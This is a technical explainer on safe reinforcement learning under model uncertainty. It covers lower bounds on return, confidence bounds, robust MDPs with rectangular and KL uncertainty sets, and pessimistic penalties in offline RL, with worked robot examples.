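# Safe reinforcement learning with an uncertain model: optimising lower bounds on expected return

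## What does it mean to optimise a lower bound on return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must keep, such as a cap on collisions or energy use. Many methods plan with a model, which is an estimate of how the environment responds to each action. Engineers fit the model to recorded data or build it into a simulator. The model is never exactly right, so a plan that does very well in the model can earn much less reward in reality and can break limits that it kept in the model. One remedy is to rank plans by a lower bound, a number that the true average reward will very probably reach or exceed.

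### Basic definitions

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by its states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. For a delivery robot, the state could be its position and battery charge, the actions could be the directions it can drive in, and the reward could be 10 for each parcel delivered.

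A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state, such as "recharge below 20% battery, otherwise drive towards the customer". The transition model gives the probability of each next state. On a wet floor, for instance, the command to drive forward might move the robot one metre with probability 0.9 and leave it skidding on the spot with probability 0.1.

The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is its average total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

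$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery worth 10 that comes two steps from now adds 8.1.

A cost is a second number that accumulates alongside the reward, for example 1 for every collision. The goal in a constrained MDP is to find the policy with the highest return among those that keep the cost within a budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the most common version, which is to maximise the expected return $J(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi) \le d$, where $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the budget. In an example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an electric car must reach the next charging station using less energy than its battery holds. A policy that satisfies every constraint is called feasible.

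### Chance in the world and ignorance of the model

A policy's return is uncertain in advance for two reasons, and lower bounds on return address only one of them. A small example from Grand-Clément separates the two. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise; the other action reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start.

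Suppose that $p$ is known to be one half. Each round is then a coin toss, and no amount of study will make it predictable, but the expected return is certain. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 2.37 for either action. Now suppose that $p$ is either 0 or 1, but we don't know which. The outcomes are no longer random, yet an agent that always takes the second action will earn about 4.74 if $p$ is 0 and nothing if $p$ is 1.

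Data can cure the second problem and can't touch the first. The expected return $J(\pi)$ already averages over chance, so a lower bound on it protects against a wrong model and promises nothing about a single unlucky episode. (Someone who wants protection from bad luck under a known model needs a different objective, or a constraint on what may happen within an episode.)

### The argument

Suppose that a method can compute, from data, a number $L(\pi)$ for every policy under consideration, such that

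$$\Pr\big[\,L(\pi) \le J(\pi) \text{ for all } \pi\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability is over the data the method receives, and $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.05. The method picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $L$. Whenever the event in the brackets occurs, $J(\hat\pi) \ge L(\hat\pi)$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy has an expected return of at least $L(\hat\pi)$, which the designer knows before deployment. Ways to get such an $L$ include taking the lowest return over a set of plausible models, and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from an estimate of the return.

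This guarantee is cheap. If rewards are never negative, $L(\pi) = 0$ for every policy satisfies it and is no help in choosing. How good the choice is depends on how tight the bound is, though only in one place. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show this in a few lines. Let $\pi^*$ be the truly best policy. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest bound, $J(\hat\pi) \ge L(\hat\pi) \ge L(\pi^*)$, and therefore

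$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*)$$

The loss is at most the amount by which $L$ underestimates the return of the best policy. Underestimating the other policies, even by a lot, does no harm. The same argument works with any good policy in place of the best one, which is useful when the data cover a decent policy well but the best one poorly.

Underestimating a return leads the agent to pass over something good, but underestimating a cost lets it break the budget, so the method needs an upper bound $U(\pi)$ on the cost and admits only policies with $U(\pi) \le d$. If $U$ is valid for all policies at once, every admitted policy's true cost is within the budget. For the return and cost bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, a designer can allow each a 2.5% chance of error. In practice the upper bound often takes the form of a safety margin. In *Towards Probabilistically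 Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, bound how far estimation errors can push a policy over its limit, and note that tightening the limit by that amount gives exact compliance with high probability. Part of their margin shrinks as the number of trial runs grows, but the part that comes from bias in the estimates remains.

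### A bridge and a road

A robot can reach its goal by a bridge or a road. The bridge gives a return of 10, or 0 if the robot falls. The road gives a return of 6 with no risk. The robot fell twice in 100 test crossings of the bridge.

The estimated fall probability is 0.02, which makes the bridge worth 9.8. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities with a known range, gives a bound. For quantities between 0 and 1, the true mean is, with confidence $1-\delta$, at most the observed mean plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of trials. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the extra term is about 0.122, so the fall probability is at most about 0.142 and the bridge is worth at least about 8.6. This is still more than the road is worth, so on return alone the cautious robot and the naive one both cross the bridge.

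We can also require that the probability of a fall be at most 0.05. The estimate of 0.02 meets this limit but the bound of 0.142 does not, so the robot takes the road. (This limit is unrelated to the 5% chance that the test data are misleading.) If the true probability of a fall is 0.02, the robot loses 3.8 in expected reward on each trip by taking the road.

Much of that sacrifice comes from the choice of inequality. Hoeffding's bound uses only the range of the outcomes, so it doesn't account for how little rare events vary from sample to sample. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the exact binomial probabilities. It finds the largest fall probability at which two or fewer falls in 100 would still happen 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a way to certify trained policies from test episodes, uses this bound because its confidence level is valid at every sample size.

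| Test data | Method | Fall probability at most | Bridge worth at least | Choice under the 0.05 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 falls in 100 | plain estimate | 0.02 (no guarantee) | 9.8 (no guarantee) | bridge |
| 2 falls in 100 | Hoeffding | 0.142 | 8.6 | road |
| 2 falls in 100 | exact binomial | 0.062 | 9.4 | road |
| 4 falls in 200 | Hoeffding | 0.107 | 8.9 | road |
| 4 falls in 200 | exact binomial | 0.045 | 9.5 | bridge |

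If the robot falls on a steady 2% of crossings, the exact upper bound on its fall rate drops below 0.05, low enough for it to use the bridge, after between 150 and 200 crossings. Hoeffding's bound takes about 1,665. Someone has to arrange those crossings, since a robot that keeps to the road learns nothing about the bridge. After $n$ trials without failure, the 95% upper bound is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Even with no falls, it takes 59 crossings to get below 0.05.

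The last row of the table assumes that the designer ran only one test. If the designer tested at 100 crossings, failed, and tested again at 200, the procedure had two chances to go wrong. Splitting the 5% error evenly between the two tests raises the bound for 4 falls in 200 to about 0.0504, and the bridge narrowly fails the test. Both bounds also assume independent trials, but *Physical AI* cautions that robot trials can share a setup, an operator or a long continuous run. A hundred crossings on one calm afternoon are therefore weaker evidence than a hundred independent crossings.

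With more complicated data, the differences between bounds become enormous. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) bounds the return of a policy using 100,000 runs of a different policy on a toy driving problem. It weights each run by how much more likely that run would have been under the policy being evaluated, and such a weight can in principle exceed a billion. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the estimate is 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of about −5.8 million. The paper's own inequality, which caps extreme values before averaging, gives 0.154 on the same data.

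### Why the bound must hold for every candidate at once

The robot had only one uncertain option. Suppose it had a thousand bridges to choose from, each with a true fall probability of 0.10, and tested each of them 100 times. The chance that at least one shows two falls or fewer is about 86%. The robot would pick that bridge, and the exact 95% upper bound computed for it alone would be no more than 0.062, which is below the true probability. The error comes from how the bridge was picked, because a 95% bound is wrong up to 5% of the time and searching through many candidates tends to find those cases.

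The effect can arise even when each policy's estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest true value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing the phenomenon in 2006 as the "optimizer's curse".

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, made the asymmetry exact. Let $\hat J$ be whatever score the search maximises. Then

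$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \inf_{\pi}\Big(\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big] + \big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big]\Big) + \sup_{\pi}\big(\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big)$$

The first term is small if there is at least one good policy that the score doesn't badly undervalue. The last term is the largest overestimate for any policy, so one bad overestimate among millions of policies is enough to make it large. If the score is a lower bound valid for all policies, the last term is zero or less. Buckman and colleagues also argue that realistic problems come close to the worst case this inequality allows, because most policies are poor and the data contain little information about most of them, so the overestimated policy that the search selects will usually be poor.

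The simplest fix is the union bound. With $N$ candidates, computing each bound at error level $\delta/N$ keeps the chance that any of them fails to at most $\delta$. For the thousand bridges, this raises the exact upper bound on the winner from 0.062 to about 0.138, which covers the true 0.10. The bounds loosen slowly as $N$ grows, because Hoeffding's margin depends on the logarithm of $N$. At 100 trials, the margin rises from 0.122 for one candidate to 0.223 for a thousand. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses the union bound to confirm many robot policies together at 95% confidence.

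Another fix is to search for a policy on one part of the data and test only the best candidate on the rest. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, point out that testing even two candidates on the same data can double the error rate to $2\delta$, and they reserve four fifths of their data for one final test.

Neither repair helps if the model has a systematic error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built a synthetic version of a real problem, the assignment of refugees to cities, in which by construction no policy could raise employment above random assignment. The standard practice of scoring the optimised policy with a fitted model reported gains of around 60%. Separate data and separate models for the search and the evaluation do not cure this in general, because both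 models can share a bias that the search then exploits. The finding bears directly on lower bounds: one that allows only for sampling noise is not a lower bound when the model is also wrong in shape. (The critique was about the evaluation method. The team behind one of the original refugee studies has since found gains with estimates that use no such model.)

### Limits on the average, on the episode and on every step

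The bridge problem had one crossing and one possible accident, so the expected number of falls equalled the probability of a fall. In longer tasks the two can differ, and "safe" can mean quite different things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides safety limits into expected, probabilistic and state-wise ones.

A limit on average cost caps the expected total cost, $C(\pi) \le d$, so it permits bad episodes as long as good ones offset them. A per-episode limit caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state, $\Pr[\text{some state in the episode is unsafe}] \le \xi$. A policy that spends 20 steps in an unsafe state in 1% of its episodes averages 0.2 unsafe steps per episode, and so does a policy that spends a single step there in 20% of its episodes. Their failure probabilities, however, are 0.01 and 0.20.

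The probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a designer can keep the probability at or below 0.05 by capping the expected number at 0.05. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation. It would reject the first of the two policies above, even though that policy fails in only 1% of episodes. The cap must also apply to an undiscounted count. With a discount factor of 0.9, an accident at step 50 adds only about 0.005 to the total, so a policy could crash late in every episode and still meet a discounted limit of 0.05.

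The weaker form of a per-step limit caps the expected cost at each step. A robot that falls on at most 1% of crossings meets a cap of 0.01, but its chance of falling at least once in 50 independent crossings can reach 39%. The stronger form requires the cost to stay under the limit at every step with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues show that total budgets in general can be written in this form. For the electric car's battery, this means tracking the remaining charge and requiring that no single step use more than that.

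A hard constraint, one that no amount of extra reward can justify breaking, may be of any of these kinds, but the kinds need different evidence. Enough test runs can establish a limit on an average or on an episode's failure probability to any desired confidence. No number of runs can establish that a limit holds with probability 1, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability after $n$ trials without a failure, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, is above zero for every $n$. The designer can establish that only by knowing something about the environment beforehand, for instance that the road has no edge to fall from.

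## How is the worst case over a set of models computed?

One way to get a lower bound on return is to plan with a set of models instead of the single best-fitting one. The designer collects every transition model that the data leave plausible, works out what a policy would earn under each, and credits the policy with the lowest figure. Let $J(\pi,P)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the transition model is $P$, and let the uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ hold the plausible models. A robust MDP is the problem

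$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ J(\pi,P)$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of $\pi$, and it plays the part of the lower bound $L(\pi)$.

If the true model is in $\mathcal P$, no policy's worst-case return can exceed its true return, because the minimum is taken over a set that includes the true model. So if $\mathcal P$ contains the true model with 95% probability, the bounds hold for all policies at once with at least that probability, as a search over policies requires. This is true even for a problem with 1,000 states and 4 actions, which has more than $10^{600}$ deterministic policies. The remaining difficulty is to construct a set that contains the true model and has a shape that a computer can search.

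Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The modern theory dates from *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003); journal versions of both appeared in 2005. Iyengar proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming carry over if the set of models has a property called rectangularity. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build the set from a recorded history so that it contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$. The policy with the best worst case over that set then earns at least its worst-case value with the same confidence.

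### Rectangular sets

A set of models is rectangular by state and action if the model can vary independently at each state-action pair. Any plausible distribution for "drive forward in the hall" can then occur with any plausible distribution for "turn left in the kitchen". The set is rectangular by state if the model can vary independently at each state, but the distributions for different actions in the same state may be linked.

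Many real uncertainties are not rectangular. Suppose a robot attempts one delivery by each of two lifts, and lift A works with probability $p$ while lift B works with probability $1-p$. Whatever $p$ is, the robot completes one delivery on average. A rectangular set lets the two probabilities vary independently, so it includes a model in which both lifts always fail, and the worst case is zero deliveries. This bound is still valid, since enlarging a set can only lower the minimum over it, but it is useless.

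An example from Grand-Clément shows the difference between the two kinds of rectangularity. Its two actions reach the good state with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. If $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the set is rectangular by state. Choosing the action by a fair coin then guarantees an expected return of about 2.37 (with $\gamma=0.9$), whereas always taking the same action has a worst case of zero. Under rectangularity by state and action, each action would have its own $p$, so both could fail to reach the good state and every policy would have a worst case of zero.

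### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value $v(s)$ of a state is the expected return from that state under an optimal policy. The Bellman equation gives this value as the maximum, over actions, of the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. We can derive the robust version by imagining an opponent who chooses the model to minimise the agent's expected return.

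Fix the agent's policy, and let the set be rectangular by state and action. In each state, the opponent picks a next-state distribution for each action, and no pick restricts any other. The opponent therefore faces an ordinary MDP, with distributions for actions and the agent's losses for rewards. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that makes the same choice whenever it returns to a state, so the opponent gains nothing by changing the model between visits. This is why a minimum over fixed models can be computed one step at a time. Letting the agent choose its best action gives

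$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

where $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of plausible next-state distributions for action $a$ in state $s$.

We can solve the equation by putting any guess for $v$ into the right-hand side and repeating with the result. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state, their updates differ by at most $\gamma d$, because averages, minima and maxima never increase the largest difference and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$. The guesses therefore converge to a unique solution. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 updates reduce the error to less than 1% of its initial size. Each update needs one small minimisation per state-action pair. For sets built from the Kullback–Leibler divergence (explained below), Nilim and El Ghaoui found that this recursion has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

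If rewards are never negative and the first guess is zero everywhere, the values never fall from one sweep to the next. A designer can then stop early and still have a lower bound on the return of the policy that picks the maximising actions.

If a set is rectangular only by state, the opponent's choices for different actions are linked, so the agent and the opponent play a small game in each state. The best policy may have to randomise, as with the fair coin. Grand-Clément shows that the recursion still finds an optimal policy if the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. That policy also maximises expected return for one particular model in the set.

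### What is lost without rectangularity

With a general set, even computing the worst-case return of one given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on every instance. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors that turns a classic route puzzle into such a computation. A traveller moves between $n$ towns joined by one-way roads and earns 1 on every visit to the home town. The uncertainty set contains every transition model that uses only these roads and in which the probabilities of entering each town, like those of leaving it, add up to 1. The condition on entering links the transition probabilities of different towns, so the set is not rectangular.

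The opponent wants to keep the traveller away from home. Under the linking condition, the average time between visits home is at most $n$ steps. The worst-case return equals its lower bound, $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, only if every trip home takes exactly $n$ steps, which requires a tour that visits each town once and returns home. Deciding whether a map has such a tour is NP-hard, so a fast way to evaluate policies would also give a fast way to solve this problem.

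*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard even when the set contains only two models. Evaluating a given policy is easy in this case, since one can compute its return under each model and take the lower. In Li's construction, stated in terms of rewards, the agent goes through a list of numbers and chooses between two actions at each. One action earns the number under the first model only, and the other earns it under the second model only. A deterministic policy therefore splits the list into two groups, and its worst-case return is the smaller of their sums. This return can reach half the total only if the list divides into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether it does is the NP-hard partition problem. A different construction extends the result to randomised policies.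 Li also found a two-model problem in which a policy is better than all nearby policies but is not the best overall, so a method that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck.

The best policy may also need memory. If $p$ in the coin-like example can only be 0 or 1, the best policy without memory is still the fair coin, worth 2.37. A policy with memory can toss the coin once to choose an action, then repeat that action for good if it reached the good state and switch for good if it didn't. Its return is $0.9\times(0.5+0.81/0.19)\approx 4.29$ under either model. This set is rectangular by state because only one state is uncertain, but it isn't convex, and adding the model with $p=0.5$ would leave the agent nothing to learn. Wiesemann and colleagues proved that memory can be necessary for general sets.

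Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is largely necessary. The robust Bellman equation gives the right optimum for all rewards, starting states and discount factors only if the set of models is rectangular by state once all mixtures of its members are added. Designers therefore often enlarge a set until it is rectangular, which loosens the bound. Some sets regain part of the lost tightness by limiting how many parameters can be wrong at once. Budgets on costs add a difficulty even when the set is rectangular, because the model that is worst for the return may not be the worst for the cost.

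### The inner problem for three next states

The remaining task is to compute the minimum over $p$ inside the equation. Suppose the robot drives towards a customer and can end up at the door, in the corridor or stuck. The values of these states are 10, 6 and 0, including the immediate reward and the discount. The estimated probabilities $\hat p$ are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which give a mean of 8.2.

The simplest set is an L1 ball. It contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the estimate, $\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|$, is at most a radius $\varepsilon$. The lowest mean comes from taking probability from the best state and giving it to the worst. Each unit moved counts twice, since one entry falls and another rises, so a radius of 0.2 allows a move of 0.1. The worst distribution is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 7.2. If the best state runs out of probability, the next best supplies the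 rest. Until then,

$$\min_{p}\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')=\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')v(s')-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(\max v-\min v)$$

The move goes to the worst state even if the action could never lead there. A designer who knows that a robot can't cross a building in one step should exclude models that allow such jumps from the set.

### From data to a radius

The radius has to be large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. The Weissman bound gives it for $k$ possible next states and $n$ independent samples of one state-action pair:

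$$\Pr\big[\|\hat p-p\|_1\ge\varepsilon\big]\le(2^k-2)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

It follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. The L1 distance is twice the largest underestimate or overestimate of the probability of any group of next states. There are $2^k-2$ groups that are neither empty nor complete, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for each. Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ gives

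$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big((2^k-2)/\delta\big)}{n}}$$

For three next states and 95% confidence, the L1 radius of the uncertainty set is about 0.31 with 100 samples and 0.10 with 1,000. With only ten samples it is 0.98, and the robot's action is worth 3.3 instead of 8.2. A robust planner therefore tends to avoid actions with few samples.

Each of these radii covers one state-action pair, but the guarantee for all policies requires every pair's ball to contain its true distribution. With 4,000 pairs, the union bound requires an error level of $\delta/4000$ for each.

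| Samples per pair | Pairs covered at 95% | L1 radius | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.31 | 6.65 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 7.71 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 0.51 | 5.64 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.16 | 7.39 |

The radius grows slowly with the number of state-action pairs, which enters through a logarithm, but much faster with the number of possible next states. If each of the 4,000 pairs could lead to any of 1,000 states, the radius at 100 samples per pair would be 3.75. Two distributions can be at most 2 apart, so the ball would exclude nothing. Reducing the radius to 0.31 would take nearly 15,000 samples per pair, or about 59 million in total.

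The ball is safe because it covers all possible next-state values at once. If the values 10, 6 and 0 had been fixed in advance, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the mean with 100 samples would give a better lower bound for one pair, 6.98 instead of 6.65. But the planner computes these values from the same data and then maximises over them, so this bound may not hold.

### Kullback–Leibler balls and other distances

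The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p\|\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\big(p(s')/\hat p(s')\big)$, is another measure of how far a distribution $p$ lies from the estimate. The minimum over a KL ball looks like a search over whole distributions, but it reduces to a search over one number. Put a price $\beta$ on divergence and minimise the mean value plus $\beta$ times the divergence. The solution multiplies each estimated probability by $e^{-v(s')/\beta}$ and rescales, so bad states gain probability smoothly. Substituting this back gives the dual formula, which Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, use in their learning algorithm:

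$$\min_{D(p\|\hat p)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_p[v]=\sup_{\beta\ge0}\Big\{-\beta\ln\mathbb E_{\hat p}\big[e^{-v/\beta}\big]-\beta\varepsilon\Big\}$$

For the robot with a KL radius of 0.02, the best $\beta$ is about 17.4. The worst distribution is roughly 0.62, 0.22 and 0.16, with a mean of 7.54. Pinsker's inequality places this KL ball inside the L1 ball of radius 0.2, so its worst-case mean cannot be lower than the L1 ball's 7.2.

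The right-hand side of the formula is a maximum over $\beta$, so any $\beta$ gives a valid lower bound on the worst case, though a badly chosen one makes the bound looser.

In the form used here, however, a KL ball contains no distribution that gives positive probability to a state whose estimated probability is zero. If the robot gets stuck 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it won't get stuck in any of 20 trials. A KL ball around the observed frequencies then treats getting stuck as impossible, however large its radius, whereas an L1 ball includes distributions in which the robot can get stuck.

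Total variation, which is half the L1 distance, suits problems with few possible next states and observed transition counts from which to set a radius. Computing the inner minimum then requires only a sort. KL balls suit large or continuous problems because the dual formula uses only averages under the nominal model, which can be estimated with samples from a simulator or learned model. Neither measure accounts for how close states are to each other. If a simulator always places the robot exactly 5 centimetres from where it really stops, the total variation between the simulated and real outcomes is the largest possible and the KL divergence is infinite.

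Integral probability metrics can handle that case. They measure the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, over a chosen class of functions. With functions that change by at most 1 per metre, the result is the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.05 metres in the simulator example. If the value function changes by at most $\ell$ per metre, the mean value can fall by at most $\ell$ times the distance, or $0.05\,\ell$ for a radius of 0.05 metres. The designer then needs a trustworthy limit on how steeply the value changes, which is hard to justify near the top of a staircase, where the value can change sharply over a short distance.

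### Confidence sets and credible sets

The sets built from the Weissman bound are confidence sets. Whatever the true model is, a 95% confidence set would contain it in at least 95% of repeated draws of the data. A Bayesian credible set starts from a prior, a probability distribution over models that expresses what the designer believed before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, and a 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability.

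The credible bound and the confidence bound can nearly agree when there is plenty of data or the prior is vague. After 20 trials without a fall, for example, a uniform prior gives a credible bound of 13.3% on the fall probability, and the confidence bound is 13.9%. But if earlier work on similar robots justifies a prior with a mean of 1% and the weight of about 100 trials (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99), the credible bound drops to 2.5%, low enough to pass a limit of 5%.

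That gain comes entirely from the prior. If the new robot has a worse gripper than the old ones, the guarantee still holds for the 13.9% but not for the 2.5%. Credible sets are attractive when data are scarce and the prior has independent support, such as measurements of comparable machines. With either kind of set, the 95% has to apply to all state-action pairs jointly for the bound to cover every policy.

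### Large state spaces

A robot whose state consists of camera images and joint angles almost never visits the same state twice, so an algorithm can't estimate its model by counting transitions for each state-action pair. Recent methods keep the robust Bellman equation but replace its parts with neural networks.

Cui and colleagues place a KL ball around the nominal distribution at every state and action, and train on a fixed dataset. Applying the dual formula directly would require a separate search for $\beta$ at every state-action pair, so they learn one function that gives $\beta$ for all pairs. They also train a generative model to produce several possible next states for each recorded one, because a single sample is inadequate given the logarithm in the formula. On five continuous control tasks under common perturbations, the method achieved up to 9.8 times the average reward of soft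 actor-critic, the standard algorithm it builds on. Training took over 80% less time than it did for an earlier robust method that uses total variation.

Their convergence proof covers the exact procedure with finitely many actions, but not the version with neural networks and continuous actions. The algorithm maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\alpha$. With $|A|$ actions, the bonus can raise the computed value by up to $\alpha\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$, so the designer has to subtract this amount to get a lower bound on return without the bonus. With four actions, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this amount is 2.8.

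Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train a network to predict $\eta=1/\beta$ from the current state and, optionally, the action. They show that an error of size $\delta$ in $\eta$ changes the updated value by at most a constant times $\delta^2$, because the dual formula is flat near its maximum. They also explain why taking the lowest value among $m$ sampled next states is wrong for a KL ball. This puts all the probability on one sample, which gives a divergence of $\ln m$ from the uniform distribution over the samples. With ten samples that is 2.3, more than a hundred times the radius of 0.02 used above.

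Any $\eta$ in the dual formula gives a valid lower bound if the average inside the logarithm is exact. When that average is estimated from a few samples, the resulting bound is too high on average, by Jensen's inequality, and therefore less safe. For the delivery robot, ten samples miss the stuck state 35% of the time, and the calculation then leaves that state out. As a further safeguard, Kim and Sreenath use a collection of simulators with different physical parameters and give more weight to those in which the policy does badly. An unfavourable friction value then applies in every state at once, as it would in reality, rather than varying independently from state to state.

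Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove the strongest theorem of the three in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*. In each round, their method looks for the policy that maximises worst-case return minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. They prove that the worst-case return never falls between rounds and that the sequence converges to an optimal robust policy. The implementation approximates the uncertainty set with a handful of learned models, and each update uses whichever model gives the lowest value at that state and action. On D4RL, a standard benchmark for learning from fixed datasets where 100 marks expert performance, the method scored 109.4 on one hopping-robot dataset, the best of eight methods, but 90.7 on expert data for a running robot, where the best result was 107.2.

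Those scores measure how much the policies earned in the benchmark's simulator, and a policy can earn a lot even if its computed lower bound is false. The theorems concern the worst case over whatever set the designer supplies. A few networks trained on the same recordings are very unlikely to include the true model, and where data are scarce they can all be wrong in the same direction. Their disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it has no confidence level, unlike the Weissman radius.

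## How can a penalty for uncertainty turn an estimate into a lower bound?

A robust planner has to solve a small minimisation at every state and action. It takes less computation to get a lower bound by computing the return in one learned model and subtracting an allowance for the model's errors. Most work on this approach comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try out actions. The simulation lemma gives the size of the allowance by converting errors in predicting a single step into an error in the whole return.

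### The simulation lemma

Let $P$ be the true transition model, $\hat P$ the learned one, and $V^\pi(s)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in the real environment. A wrong prediction matters only if it misjudges the value of the next state. The one-step error is therefore

$$g(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(s,a)}[V^\pi(s')]$$

Now imagine that the first $j$ transitions come from the learned model and all later ones from the real environment, and let $W_j$ be the expected return of this hybrid. $W_0$ is the true return, and as $j$ grows $W_j$ approaches the return in the learned model. $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ only in where transition $j+1$ comes from, since both continue in the real environment afterwards. Their difference is therefore $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the expected one-step error at that point. Adding up the differences gives

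$$J(\pi,\hat P)-J(\pi,P)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat P}\big[g(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) adapts this proof from earlier work. The expectation is over states that the policy visits in the learned model, so a planner can simulate them.

The lemma is exact, but $g$ depends on the unknown $P$ and $V^\pi$. Suppose the designer has a number $u(s,a)$ that is at least the total-variation distance between $\hat P(s,a)$ and $P(s,a)$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and misplacing a fraction $u$ of the probability changes the mean value by at most $u/(1-\gamma)$. (If rewards can also be as low as −1, the range of values doubles, and so does this limit.) The designer then plans in the learned model with the penalised reward

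$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Every policy's penalised return is a lower bound on its true return, because the limit on $g$ holds whatever the policy does later. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so any standard planner can solve it. Adding the penalty to a cost, instead of subtracting it from a reward, gives an upper bound on the cost.

### How loose the bound can be

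Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step while it keeps moving, and $\gamma=0.99$, so its return is at most 100. In the learned model the robot moves forever, so its return is 100. In reality it gets permanently stuck with probability 0.01 at each step, so the total-variation error is 0.01 and the true return is $1/(1-0.99^2)\approx 50.25$. The lemma gives the gap between these returns exactly. The model overestimates the expected next value by $0.01\times 50.25\approx 0.5025$ at every step, and the discount weights sum to 99, so the total overestimate is about 49.75.

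The designer doesn't know that a moving robot is worth 50.25, so has to allow for a value as high as 100. The penalty is then 0.99 per step, and with an error of 0.01 everywhere, the total correction is 99 out of a maximum of 100. This leaves a lower bound of 1, which is valid but too low to be much use.

The robust Bellman equation gives a much tighter lower bound from the same information. Its worst case moves 0.01 of the probability to the stuck state, so the value solves $v=1+0.99\times0.99\,v$, which again gives 50.25. The robust planner multiplies the model error by the spread of values it has just computed, whereas the fixed penalty multiplies it by the largest spread the rewards allow.

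The correction is $\gamma u/(1-\gamma)$ as a share of the maximum return. With an error of $u = 0.01$, it is 9% of the maximum return at $\gamma=0.9$ and 99% at $\gamma=0.99$. To keep the correction near 10% at $\gamma=0.99$, the error must be about 0.001. By the Weissman bound, that takes about 2.4 million samples for a single state-action pair with three possible next states.

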